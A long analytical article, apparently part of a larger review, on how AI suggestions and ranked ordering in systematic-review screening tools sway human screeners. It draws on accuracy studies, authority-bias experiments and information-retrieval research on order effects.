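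The TiAb Review Plugin, a free Chrome extension, includes the rebuilt ASReview ranking and can also send every title and abstract to a large language model. The model returns a probability of inclusion, reasons and the passages it used as evidence. The plugin prompts the model to include a record when in doubt. The team sets the probability at which a record counts as included with a slider. When a screener later opens the record, the plugin shows the probability and reasons with the abstract and highlights the passages.

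The model might give the running study a score of 0.45, output a note that the abstract doesn't mention randomisation, and highlight the words about allocation. With the slider at 0.5, the screener sees a suggestion to exclude, but at 0.4 the same output becomes a suggestion to include. The team's choice of cut-off therefore determines whether the tool might influence the screener towards including or excluding borderline records.

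At the abstract stage, the plugin's blind-screening switch hides only colleagues' decisions and leaves the model's visible. At the full-text stage, the default setting highlights passages in a single colour and hides the model's decision and probability until the team turns blinding off. Kataoka and colleagues say they designed it this way to keep the human reviewer blinded. That reason applies more strongly to abstracts, where wrong exclusions are harder to recover. Kataoka and colleagues evaluated the model's accuracy but did not test whether screeners change their decisions after seeing its output.

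CoSLR, a prototype from Tampere University in Finland, also uses large language models but leaves screening to people. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researcher looks through the search results, chooses the relevant papers and uploads them. The models draft research questions and search terms before this step, and summaries and a report after it. The researcher would see the running study with no suggestion to include or exclude it.

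CoSLR's user study has some relevance to deference because participants rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used the system for about 15 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, 22 of them (34.9%) chose 4 or 5 and 19 (30.2%) chose 1 or 2. These ratings are stated attitudes, and the system made no screening suggestions, so the study can't show how often people check or change such suggestions.

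### How openly each display states an exclusion

The table shows what a screener would see for the running study, using the invented outputs above. The displays are ordered from least to most open.

| Display | Tools | What the screener sees | Effect of blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in an order | ASReview, EPPI-Reviewer, Covidence | The record arrives late, without comment | Hiding colleagues' decisions leaves the order unchanged |
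| Score | DistillerSR, Nested Knowledge | 0.2 | Nested Knowledge has a setting that hides its probabilities |
| Label | Rayyan's ratings | One thumb down | Blind Mode leaves the ratings visible |
| Decision with reasons, after the screener has decided | Rayyan's AI Reviewer | "Include", with a note on each criterion | Blind Mode hides it |
| Decision with reasons, before the screener decides | TiAb Review Plugin | 0.45, "exclude", with reasons and highlighted passages | Blinding leaves it visible at the abstract stage |

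Rayyan's AI Analyzer belongs with the TiAb Review Plugin in the last row, except that the screener has to ask for its advice.

Showing a reason for a suggestion can either reduce or increase deference. A screener who reads that an abstract "doesn't mention randomisation" can see that the trial may still have been randomised, but the reason can also persuade them to accept the suggestion. A low ranking offers no explanation the screener can check, and it may affect decisions without the screener noticing. Only experiments can settle how strongly each display influences screeners.

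The displays also differ in whether they present suggestions to include and exclude symmetrically. Rayyan's thumbs are symmetrical, with two levels in each direction and a neutral symbol between them. In a ranked list, however, the screener sees the likely inclusions first, while fresh, and the likely exclusions at the end of a long run of rejections. A comparison of how strongly a ranked list sways screeners towards inclusion and towards exclusion would have to separate the effect of the ranking from that of fatigue.

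### How often current suggestions are wrong

Evaluations use sensitivity to measure wrong suggestions to exclude and precision to measure wrong suggestions to include. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that a tool labels "include"; the tool wrongly labels the rest "exclude". Precision is the share of "include" labels that are correct, so at a precision of 10%, nine in ten "include" labels are wrong.

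In a test of large language models on the full search results of 23 Cochrane reviews, sensitivity ranged from 0.756 to 1.000 and precision from 0.004 to 0.096, so at the lowest precision only one "include" label in 250 was correct. A 2026 comparison tested how well ChatGPT and Copilot identified physiotherapy trials among 10,793 newly published records. Compared with the decisions of two people who screened the records independently, with a third to resolve disagreements, ChatGPT had a recall of 88% and a precision of 44%, and Copilot had 87% and 48%.

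Kataoka and colleagues tested the plugin with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on five datasets from reviews about sepsis, where between 0.5% and 2% of the records were relevant. Recall ranged from 94% to 100% and precision from 2% to 15%. They had chosen the model's settings using a different dataset, from a review of animal studies of depression.

| Test | Relevant records wrongly labelled "exclude" | "Include" labels that were wrong |
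|---|---|---|
| Language models, 23 Cochrane reviews | 0 to 24% | 90 to 99.6% |
| ChatGPT, physiotherapy records | 12% | 56% |
| Copilot, physiotherapy records | 13% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, five sepsis datasets | 0 to 6% | 85 to 98% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, depression dataset | 4% | 47% |

The figures in the right-hand column look alarming mostly because relevant records are rare. In the depression dataset, where 14% of records were relevant, Gemini labelled 96.1% of the relevant records "include" and correctly rejected 86.3% of the irrelevant ones, which gave a precision of 53%. If it were just as good at telling the two apart in a search of 1,000 records with only 10 relevant ones, it would label about 10 relevant and 136 irrelevant records "include", and precision would fall to 7%. The same calculation gives a precision of 3% when 0.5% of records are relevant and 13% when 2% are, close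 to what Kataoka and colleagues found on the sepsis datasets.

"Exclude" labels, by contrast, are almost always right because relevant records are rare. In the same search of 1,000 records, the model gives about 855 "exclude" labels, and on average fewer than one is wrong. Even if the model missed 24% of the relevant records, the worst result in the Cochrane test, only two or three of those labels would be wrong. In that case, a screener who followed every "exclude" label would be right more than 99% of the time but would still lose about a quarter of the relevant studies.

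The share of relevant records wrongly labelled "exclude" matters most for the review. The worked example of 200 relevant records assumed 10%, which is lower than the figures for ChatGPT and Copilot and higher than those for Gemini. It is also close to the 13% of relevant studies that a single screener missed in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial. Kataoka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 screening models with a less favourable pooled sensitivity of 0.81 (95% CI 0.62–0.92), at which 19% of relevant records would be wrongly labelled.

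The Oregon team's results with DistillerSR look much better for both exclusions and inclusions, partly because the team relied on the software only for extreme scores. Trevino reports that in the team's depression review, excluding every record that scored below 0.15 would have removed more than 5,000 records correctly and 7 wrongly. Including every record that scored above 0.85 would have kept more than 1,000 correctly and 68 wrongly. The team chose these cut-offs by comparing the scores with its own past decisions, and the software had also been trained on the team's decisions, so the results might be worse in a new review.

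These figures will also age quickly. The physiotherapy comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and EPPI-Reviewer scheduled its own GPT-4o service for retirement in October 2026. Newer models don't necessarily miss fewer studies. When Kataoka and colleagues ran nine more models on the depression dataset, none exceeded the 96.1% recall of the Gemini model they started with. The most recent models tended to have higher precision but lower recall, so they made fewer wrong suggestions to include and more wrong suggestions to exclude.

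## A randomised experiment with AI recommendations and disapprovals

If newer models make more wrong suggestions to exclude, it matters more whether screeners follow them. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a preprint posted on PsyArXiv in January 2026, tests this with an abstract screening task. One group screens without AI, and separate groups receive suggestions to include and suggestions to exclude.

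According to the preprint's summary, AI suggestions strongly influenced screening decisions in all three samples. The summary gives no inclusion rates or effect sizes. It also doesn't separate the effects of suggestions to include and suggestions to exclude, so it doesn't show whether suggestions to exclude influence people more.

### Three AI conditions and three journal labels

The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each participant judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with no journal information. The researchers call this a 3 × 3 mixed design because the AI condition varies between people and the journal label varies within each person's set of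 abstracts.

If the running study of exercise and depression had been among the abstracts, one group would have seen it with an AI recommendation, another with an AI disapproval and the third with neither. Any of the three groups might have seen it under the name of a leading medical journal.

The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The group without AI provides p0, the unaided inclusion rate. Anyone with the inclusion rates for relevant and irrelevant abstracts in each condition, six numbers in all, could therefore calculate both pulls for both kinds of abstract.

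Journal prestige had a limited effect, mainly making participants more likely to wrongly include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal's name. This suggests that participants didn't simply follow any cue on the screen. But they had more reason to follow the AI's verdict on an abstract than the journal's name, which has little bearing on whether a study meets the criteria.

### Why a strong effect leaves the asymmetry open

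The summary describes the AI appraisals as "a strong and consistent authority cue". That description would fit very different combinations of effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that the recommendation group included 90% of the relevant abstracts and the disapproval group included 50%. If the group without AI included 70%, each kind of appraisal shifted decisions by 20 percentage points. If that group included 85%, recommendations raised inclusion by 5 points and disapprovals lowered it by 35. If it included 55%, recommendations raised inclusion by 35 points and disapprovals lowered it by 5.

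The difference between the two pulls is also harder to measure than either pull alone. Exclusion pull minus inclusion pull equals 2p0 − p+ − p−, so chance error in the unaided rate counts twice. If the three groups are the same size and inclusion rates vary equally from person to person in each, the margin of error for the difference is √3 (about 1.7) times the margin for a single pull.

An even split of 977 people puts about 326 in each AI condition. Assuming individual inclusion rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points for one pull and 5 points for the difference between the two pulls. Within one of the three samples, with about 109 people per condition, the margin for that difference would be about 9 points. The whole experiment could easily detect a 30-point asymmetry like the one in the example, but a single sample could miss a 5-point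 difference.

### Appraisals that all point the same way

According to the summary, each participant saw AI appraisals in only one direction, either for inclusion or for exclusion. A real tool labels some records "include" and others "exclude", and a screener can learn something from the difference. If every abstract carries the same appraisal, the appraisals can shift a participant's threshold for inclusion, but they can't directly help the participant tell relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones.

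Recommending every abstract gives reviewers no information about which ones to include, so it should increase correct and false inclusions together. Disapproving every abstract should reduce both. The decision threshold moved in a similar way in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, although their AI's recommendations did contain information.

One-sided appraisals are also a problem because their credibility depends on the share of relevant abstracts. If half the abstracts are relevant, an AI that recommends everything and an AI that disapproves of everything are each right half the time. In a search where 5.5% of the records are relevant, the first is right 5.5% of the time and the second 94.5%. A screener would soon see that the first was useless, but could think the second was excellent for a long time. An experiment with a balanced set of abstracts might therefore find that recommendations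 and disapprovals influence screeners equally, even if disapprovals had more influence in a real search.

The word "authority" in the preprint's title is an interpretation of the effect. Participants may have followed the AI because of its status, or they may have treated its verdict as evidence, like a second opinion from a competent colleague. Showing another group the same appraisals under a colleague's name could help separate these explanations. The distinction matters to review teams because accurate information about the tool's errors should correct a mistaken belief about its reliability but may do less to reduce deference to its status.

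### From the participants to working screeners

The three samples differ in region, education and occupation, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one group of students. However, people with professional jobs aren't necessarily experienced screeners, and experience could weaken or strengthen deference. Someone who knows the criteria well needs less advice, but may also have learned to trust a good tool after using it for years.

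Real searches return few relevant records, about 5% in the 25 reviews that Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues examined. Experiments usually need a higher share, because a participant who screened 40 abstracts at that rate would see only about two relevant ones. But people who expect many relevant abstracts may include more readily, which changes p0 and therefore how large each pull can be.

A working screener reads far more abstracts than most experiments can ask volunteers to read. Reliance on the tool may grow over thousands of records if it seems to make no mistakes, or drop sharply after one obvious mistake, and a short session would miss both changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) discusses how to define and measure effects in experiments where people use an algorithm repeatedly.

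The stakes are also lower in an experiment, where a wrongly rejected abstract doesn't damage any review. Screeners who know that a missed trial could alter a treatment guideline may read more carefully and defer less, though deadlines push them to read less carefully and defer more.

It also matters whether participants could learn how reliable the AI was. A review team can test a tool on records it has already decided and tell its screeners how often the tool was wrong. Without such a test, screeners have to judge the tool by reading the abstracts themselves. In the experiment, participants who saw the AI recommend plainly irrelevant abstracts could have worked out that its recommendations were worthless. The strong overall effect suggests that many people either didn't notice this or didn't trust their own reading enough to ignore the AI.

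### Clinicians who saw scores and reasons

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a richer display on people with medical expertise. Their language model, LEADS, checks whether a study fits a review's population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It rates each of the four "yes" (1), "partial" (0.5), "uncertain" (0) or "no" (−1), and the study's score is the average. The running study might get "uncertain" for population, because the abstract omits the students' ages, and "yes" for the other three, which gives 0.75.

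Fifteen clinicians each worked through ten review topics in their own field, choosing up to 10 studies from a list of 30 for each topic. They had no help on five topics, and on the other five they had a spreadsheet that ranked the 30 studies and showed LEADS's scores, ratings on each criterion and reasons.

With LEADS, the clinicians found 81% of the studies that the published reviews had included, compared with 78% without it. If every topic had ten such studies, that would be about 22 more studies across the 75 assisted topics. The average time per topic fell from 580 to 449 seconds. The reported saving is 20.8%, although the two averages give 22.6%.

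Even without help, these clinicians screened fast, taking about 19 seconds per study compared with the usual estimate of 54 seconds per abstract. People who read that quickly may rely more on a score than careful screeners would.

According to the paper's results section, participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI for half of their topics, but according to its methods section, the experiments were not randomised. If somebody chose which topics got AI help, easier topics could explain some or all of the three-point gain.

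Even with proper randomisation, the limit of ten choices would prevent a clean estimate of how much high scores encourage inclusion or low scores encourage exclusion. When a clinician fills all ten places, each study included because of a high score displaces another. The overall inclusion rate is then one third with or without LEADS, so the average change across the 30 studies is zero regardless of the scores' effect. A relevant study might be left out because its own score was low or because another study's score was high. The clinicians also saw the ranking, scores and reasons together, so their separate effects can't be distinguished.

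Participants reported that the scores were especially useful at the extremes, where they could quickly exclude a study scored −1 and include one scored 1. A score of −1 means that the study failed every criterion, so quickly excluding it is probably safe. Wang, Cao and colleagues report that human reviewers excluded nearly all the studies that LEADS excluded, and they treat this as evidence that the model is reliable. If those reviewers could see the scores, some of the agreement may have been deference. But at least 20 of the 30 studies on each list were not in the published review, so people would have excluded many of them unaided.

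The paper claims a larger benefit on difficult topics, which it identifies by how long the work took. On topics that took more than 900 seconds, clinicians found 89% of the studies with LEADS and 76% without it. But LEADS also made the work faster, so a topic that took 900 seconds with it would probably have taken longer without it. The assisted and unassisted topics in that group may therefore not have been equally hard.

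### Coloured circles in a Covid-19 review

SeroTracker is a continually updated review of studies on how many people have antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. Its team was screening 800 to 1,000 new abstracts a week in Covidence when it built an extra display for screening. The display put a coloured circle beside each title, from red for "not recommended" to dark green for "strongly recommended", and highlighted key parts of the abstract. *A real-world evaluation of the implementation of NLP technology in abstract screening* (Perlman-Arrow, Loo and colleagues, 2022) compared the team's work with and without the display.

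The researchers took 400 abstracts that the team had already screened, including 91 and excluding 309. They mixed these into the normal workload over two weeks without the tool, then again, after a week's break, over two weeks with it. They treated the team's original decisions as correct.

Agreement with the original inclusions (recall) rose from 0.81 to 0.90, and precision rose from 0.88 to 0.92. The table converts these figures into approximate numbers of abstracts. The last column uses one of the tool's cut-offs, at which the tool had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.827.

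| | Team without the tool | Team with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, of 91 originally included | 74 | 82 | 91 |
| Kept, of 309 originally excluded | 10 | 7 | 19 |

The team's decisions moved toward the tool's recommendations on the originally included abstracts. Of the other abstracts, the tool alone would have kept 19, but the assisted team kept only about 7, so it must have rejected at least 12 that the tool recommended at this cut-off. The assisted team was mainly better at reproducing the original distinction between the two kinds of abstract, as one would expect with an accurate tool. In signal detection terms, its d′ rose from about 2.7 to 3.3, while its threshold c fell only slightly, from about 0.48 to 0.36.

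However, the tool had an advantage in this comparison. It had learned from 25,000 of the team's earlier screening decisions, and the team's earlier decisions were also the standard for accuracy. Screeners who changed their votes to match the tool would therefore tend to match the standard, even where the team had originally been wrong. The assisted round also came last, when screeners might have remembered some of the abstracts. Perlman-Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that this order affected people's votes.

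The tool also had little opportunity to cause false exclusions in this study. At the cut-off in the table, it recommended all 91 of the originally included abstracts, so none of them carried a wrong suggestion to exclude. The ChatGPT and Copilot tests on physiotherapy records suggest that other review teams can't assume their tool will recommend every abstract that should be included.

Screening time per abstract fell by 45.9% overall, but the abstracts that went forward took about as long with the tool as without it, so nearly all the saving must have come from rejected abstracts. Screeners may have read less after seeing a red circle, which could lead to automation bias, or the highlighting may have helped them find a disqualifying detail sooner, which would be harmless. Timing alone can't distinguish these explanations.

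Screeners also disagreed with each other less often when they had the tool. The researchers count this as a gain in efficiency, but two screeners who see the same AI suggestion may also agree because they both follow it when it is wrong.

Nine of the 13 team members answered a survey after the trial. They rated the recommendations the most useful feature, at 4.7 out of 5. But some warned that the circles could give a false sense of security and lead people to trust the tool instead of reading the abstract carefully. The survey can't measure how often this happened.

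### When a model's reasons change a decision

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes individual cases in which people changed their decisions after reading a language model's reasons. In a review about time pressure in software teams, both human screeners had missed a study on time pressure and improvisation that both models identified as relevant. Something similar happened in a second review. In a third, the screeners had excluded a paper because its abstract didn't state clearly enough that it dealt with participation. A model flagged it for inclusion, and the reviewers agreed after a closer look.

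These are examples of useful deference, but they don't show how often it happens, and the way the paper classifies cases favours the model. It counts a disagreement as human error when the screener revised the decision after learning from the model's reasons that they had overlooked something. A screener persuaded by a fluent but mistaken argument might look much the same. Telling the two apart would require a judge who had not read the model's reasons.

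Other experiments change the text that screeners read without adding a suggestion to include or exclude the study. *Generative AI-Assisted Title and Abstract Screening* (Vallamchetla, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) provides data from an experiment in which a language model summarised each study's population, intervention, comparison, outcome and design for screeners. If a summary left out an eligible age group, a screener could wrongly exclude the study, but because of missing information rather than an AI suggestion.

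*The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process* (2024) reports an experiment in which master's students and researchers at a Finnish university screened abstracts on paper, some in their original form and some simplified. The researchers made two sets of 20 tasks, so that a paper with its original abstract in one set had the simplified version in the other. This design compares two versions of the same paper, which the LEADS study didn't clearly do, and avoids showing anyone the same abstract twice, as the SeroTracker study did. With three sets, each abstract could have an "include" label in one, an "exclude" label in another and no label in the third. Each participant would then see a mixture of suggestions, as in a real tool, and researchers could measure how much each label shifted decisions on the same abstracts.

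## What ranked order does to relevance judgements

The effect of ranked order is harder to isolate than the effect of a label. Moving a record from 20th place to 2,000th changes the suggestion, but it also changes the records around it and how much the screener has already read.

In prioritised screening, where the records most likely to be relevant come first, these influences could push decisions in opposite directions. A screener who knows how the list works may defer to the ranking, giving early records the benefit of the doubt and rejecting any late record that isn't obviously eligible. Contrast between records would have the opposite effect. A screener who has just read ten clear trials of exercise for depression may find the running study weak by comparison, because its abstract leaves out the students' ages and the method of allocation. The same abstract may look promising after 60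 irrelevant records.

Most of the evidence comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers ask people, called assessors, to judge whether documents are relevant to a query, then use the judgements to score search engines. The task resembles abstract screening, but none of the experiments below tested people who were screening for a systematic review.

### Stricter judgements among relevant documents

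*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory study that favours contrast. People judged the same documents alongside others chosen by random sampling, by uncertainty sampling (which picks the documents a program classifies with the least confidence), or by relevance sampling (which, like prioritised screening, picks the documents a program rates most likely to be relevant).

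Assessors judged the documents relevant 54% of the time in random or uncertainty-sampled sets, but 42% in relevance-sampled sets (p < 0.0002). Trust in the selection should have raised the rate in relevance-sampled sets, because a set full of probably relevant documents gives people reason to expect that the next one is relevant. If assessors did trust the selection, a stronger effect outweighed that trust.

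The two percentages average over relevant and non-relevant documents, so they don't show whether the stricter assessors mostly dropped documents they should have kept or documents they were right to drop. If only the threshold moved, it moved by about 0.30 in Z. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, single screeners included 87% of relevant records and 21% of irrelevant ones. The same shift would lower those rates to 79% and 13%. This conversion between tasks is rough, but it suggests that the effect could be large enough to matter to a review.

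*On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* (Roegiest, 2017), a doctoral thesis on finding documents for lawsuits, reports the same effect of relevance sampling. Judging time did not differ substantially between the conditions, so the stricter assessors were apparently not just hurrying.

Smucker and Jethani (2010) had already found something similar in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*. They gave people tightly controlled search tasks and varied the precision of the results (the share that was relevant). According to Roegiest and Cormack, people were more likely to judge documents relevant in low-precision lists than in high-precision ones. Smucker and Jethani point out that this can reduce the measured benefit of a better search system. A better ranking shows people more relevant documents, but they then accept a smaller share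 of them.

Jethani (2011), in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, varied the proportion of relevant documents directly by having people judge sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% were relevant. They made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, although the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant.

The balanced set had the lowest error rate, which suggests that people changed how they judged, at least in the set with the most relevant documents. A change in the mix can alter the number of mistakes even if people judge exactly as before. For example, someone who misses many relevant documents but rarely accepts an irrelevant one will make more mistakes when more of the documents are relevant. But if people's judging hadn't changed, the error rate would rise or fall in a straight line with prevalence, and the balanced set would come halfway between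 the other two. A count of mistakes doesn't show whether people became stricter.

### Likeliest first or in random order

The older experiments showed participants the same documents in different orders. Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, used one query and 15 document descriptions that people had rated for relevance in a previous study. They randomly assigned participants to read the descriptions in descending or ascending order of relevance. Participants scored each description on a scale from 1 to 7 or on an open-ended scale, and the order affected their scores.

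Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022) report in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* that participants avoided very high and very low scores at first, perhaps to save them for later documents, so those who saw the most relevant descriptions first tended to underrate them. This behaviour, called hedging, may have little to do with abstract screening, where including one record doesn't stop a screener from including the next. The effect is in the same direction as Roegiest and Cormack's, but hedging on a seven-point scale can't explain why people in their study called fewer documents relevant.

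Sakai and colleagues' own comparison is far larger, covering 160 web search topics and 32,375 pairs of a topic and a web page, about 202 pages per topic. Twenty-four computer science students judged the pages as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Each pair received eight independent judgements, four from students who saw the topic's pages in random order and four from students who started with the pages most likely to be relevant. The second order ranked pages by how many search systems had returned them, with ties broken by how high the systems had placed them. Each student worked with both kinds of list but was not told that there were two.

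The results below come from the corrected version of the paper, since a major bug affected the original.

| | Random order | Likeliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between judgements, range across four sets | 13.1 to 15.8 seconds | 14.3 to 14.7 seconds |
| Agreement between assessors (1 is perfect) | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Average time to the first highly relevant page, range across four sets | 218 to 489 seconds | 130 to 190 seconds |

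The students gave similar numbers of each label under the two orders. This contradicts Roegiest and Cormack less than it seems to, because their sets differed in how many likely documents they contained, whereas both lists here held the same pages. If contrast makes people stricter at the start of a prioritised list and more lenient at the end, the two changes can cancel out in the total. The changes that trust would produce can also cancel out.

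Order affected which pages the students called relevant. Sakai and colleagues used each set of judgements to rank 36 search systems and measured how similar the resulting rankings were, with 1 meaning identical. On one standard score, the average similarity was 0.917 between two sets from prioritised lists, 0.892 between two sets from random lists, and 0.842 between one of each. The difference between the two kinds of list was statistically significant on three of the four scores. Chance disagreement between students would affect all three comparisons, so the lower similarity across orders suggests a systematic difference.

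The researchers conclude that prioritised order makes assessors favour pages that many systems ranked high. This would be closer to trust than to contrast, even though nobody had told the students about the ranking. The result may differ from Roegiest and Cormack's because relevant pages were common even in the random lists (about 35% of all the students' labels were "relevant" or "highly relevant"), so the pages around an early page in a prioritised list were less unusual.

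In the prioritised lists, "relevant" labels were concentrated near the top. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the ranking put relevant pages first, that students overrated the pages they saw early, or both. In a follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues tried to settle this with better judges. Seven of the researchers wrote 50 topics based on their own interests and judged the pages themselves, with 25 topics in each order, again without knowing which order they had.

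The people who wrote the topics called 31.0% of pages relevant in prioritised lists and 30.5% in random ones, and their "relevant" labels also clustered near the top of the prioritised lists. The researchers take this clustering as evidence that the ranking works, since the person who wrote a topic should know what is relevant to it. But the topic writers made those judgements in prioritised order too, so the same tendency to judge early pages more generously could have affected them. A cleaner check would take the 25 topics they judged in random order and see where the relevant pages would have ranked in the prioritised list.

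The people who wrote the topics also made mistakes. When they rechecked pages that they had rejected but hired assessors had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant.

Studies also disagree about whether ranking makes assessors more consistent with each other. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Damessie and colleagues in which assessors agreed more on prioritised lists than on random ones. The experiment used only 240 topic-document pairs, and the much larger comparison found practically no difference.

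### The start and the end of a ranked list

Suppose a search finds 4,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and the ranking puts 180 of those among the first 600. Relevant records then make up 30% of the early part and 0.6% of the rest. The table shows how many relevant records a single screener would miss. To model trust, it uses the invented rates from the earlier worked example, 95% inclusion of relevant records early and 50% late. To model contrast, it applies the shift from Roegiest and Cormack's study to the early part only.

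| | Missed in the first 600 | Missed in the last 3,400 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Trust only | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Contrast only | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| Both | 16 | 10 | 26 |

With both effects, the screener misses half of the relevant records in the late part, compared with about one in seven with neither. The total number of missed studies is almost exactly the same, so a researcher who counted only the total would conclude that the order made no difference.

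Contrast alone does the most damage because it affects the part of the list where most relevant records are. The table may exaggerate this damage, since even the early part of the list is 70% irrelevant. In a search with only ten relevant records, the effect could not build up much, because even a perfect ranking would put at most ten relevant abstracts in a row. However, a single good abstract might be enough to cause the effect. The follow-up by Sakai and colleagues cites an experiment with the Bing search engine in which people labelled documents differently depending on how relevant the previous one was.

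These experiments barely cover the conditions screeners face near the end of the list. The lowest proportion of relevant documents that Jethani tested was 10%, about twice the average in Wang and colleagues' 25 reviews and some 17 times the proportion in the late part of this example. He found that judging quality was similar at 10% and 50%, but this is little evidence of what happens when only one record in 170 is relevant.

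The length of the list also matters. In a 2004 experiment that Sakai and colleagues describe, Huang and Wang gave people between 5 and 75 documents on paper. They found no order effect with either 5 or 75 documents, and suspected that people with 75 had become too tired to consider their answers carefully. A screener may face thousands of records. If tired screeners fall back on their most frequent answer, they will reject records, and a log of their decisions would look the same as if they had trusted the ranking.

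Xu and Wang (2008) called the research on order effects inconclusive and proposed several causes, including learning and growing carelessness. In their own study, the effect of position in a reasonably long list followed a curve instead of rising or falling steadily. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin found that an assessor's consistency varies over time even when the order of the documents is unrelated to their relevance. A review team therefore can't measure deference by comparing a screener's early decisions with their late ones, because the two would probably differ in a random list too.

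### Testing whether screeners believe the ranking

A screener defers to a ranking only if they treat a record's position as evidence of its relevance. The students in Sakai and colleagues' experiment didn't know that some of their lists were ranked, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of knowing this. Roegiest and Cormack varied the surrounding documents, which changes both the standard of comparison and any expectation about the next document. Eisenberg and Barry reversed the whole sequence, which changed both a description's position and what people had read before it.

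The clinicians who used LEADS did choose studies from a ranked list, but none of them had the ranking alone.

A cleaner experiment would give every screener the same records in the same ranked order, but tell only half of them that the software had put the records most likely to be relevant first. Position, neighbouring records and amount of reading would be the same for both groups, so any difference in how they judged late records would come from what they had been told. That difference would probably understate the effect of believing the records are ranked, since some people in the uninformed group would guess the ranking from the long run of irrelevant abstracts.

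So few late records are relevant that the researchers would have to plant relevant ones. Detecting a fall in inclusion from 87% to 77% would take about 230 decisions on planted records in each group, assuming the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. If each person screened five planted records, each group would need at least 46 people, and somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

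### How one exclusion can push other records down

In an ordinary ranked list, a wrong exclusion affects one record, but with active learning it can affect others because the program learns from it. *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* lists systematic review among the uses of this kind of feedback. An exclusion made in deference to the AI could therefore influence its later suggestions.

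1. The program places the running study 900th, after 60 irrelevant records in a row. The screener expects another irrelevant one, skims the abstract and rejects it.
2. The software stores an exclusion. It can't tell a rejection based on the criteria from one based on the record's place in the list.
3. When the program retrains, words such as "students" and "lessons" count more heavily against a record.
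4. Other school trials of exercise move down the list, including some that are eligible.
5. The screener reaches them later, when expectations are even lower, or never reaches them because the team has stopped.

Retraining is part of how the software works, but it is an inference that screeners reject records because they appear late, and that these rejections add up until eligible studies rank too low for screeners to reach.

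A small calculation shows why a few wrong exclusions could matter. Suppose a team has included 20 records and excluded 200, and the word "school" appears in 2 of the included records and 10 of the excluded ones. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that combines the evidence from each word, compares how common the word is in the two groups. To avoid rates of zero, it adds one to each count and two to each total:

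(3/22) ÷ (11/202) ≈ 2.5

The word multiplies a record's odds of inclusion by 2.5. If the screener had wrongly rejected both of the included school studies, the calculation would be:

(1/20) ÷ (13/204) ≈ 0.8

"School" would now count slightly against a record. If the screener had kept those two studies and correctly rejected two more irrelevant school records, the figure would have fallen only to 2.1. Most of the damage comes from the lost inclusions, because the program has few examples of relevant records to learn from, especially at the beginning of screening. A screener who is too strict early on because of contrast could therefore harm the ranking more than one who defers to the AI later.

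The loop does not necessarily keep reinforcing itself. An eligible school trial also contains words such as "exercise", "depression" and "randomised", which will usually keep it fairly high in the ranking. If the screener includes the next school trial, the program partly corrects its ranking of such trials. Records that differ from the other relevant ones in several ways are more vulnerable to the loop, and a program is also most likely to rank them low from the start.

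A wrong exclusion can also end screening earlier. Suppose a team stops after 50 irrelevant records in a row and has counted 30 when it reaches the running study. If the screener includes the study, the count returns to zero and the team reads at least 50 more records. If the screener rejects it, the count rises to 31 and the team may stop after 19 more. Rules that estimate the share of relevant records found so far have a related weakness, because they treat the screener's decisions as correct and so leave wrongly rejected studies out of the total.

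Roegiest's thesis offers some evidence on how imperfect labels affect a ranking program, though for document searches in lawsuits. The programs were trained on labels from surrogate assessors, who stood in for the person with authority to decide what was relevant. The surrogates' labels appeared to be inferior because the surrogates had different opinions about relevance, not because they were worse at recognising it. Techniques that broadened or diversified a surrogate's idea of relevance improved results substantially, and in some cases the surrogate then rivalled the authority. This fits the worry that overly strict labels train a program on too narrow an idea of relevance.

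Deference is different from disagreement about relevance. A surrogate with a narrow view of the topic rejects certain kinds of document wherever they are ranked, whereas a deferential screener rejects whatever the program has already ranked low, and so confirms the program's mistakes. To simulate deference, researchers would have to relabel relevant records as exclusions more often the lower the program had ranked them, and then count how many eligible studies the team never reached.

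## Professional assessors who edit machine judgements

Professional assessors might be harder to sway than the students who worked through Sakai and colleagues' ranked lists. Much of the evidence on them comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation campaign that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Research teams submit results from their search systems, and NIST's assessors judge whether the texts answer the queries. NIST trains the assessors, who include retired intelligence analysts. In 2024, some of them worked by post-editing, where they could accept or change a language model's judgement.

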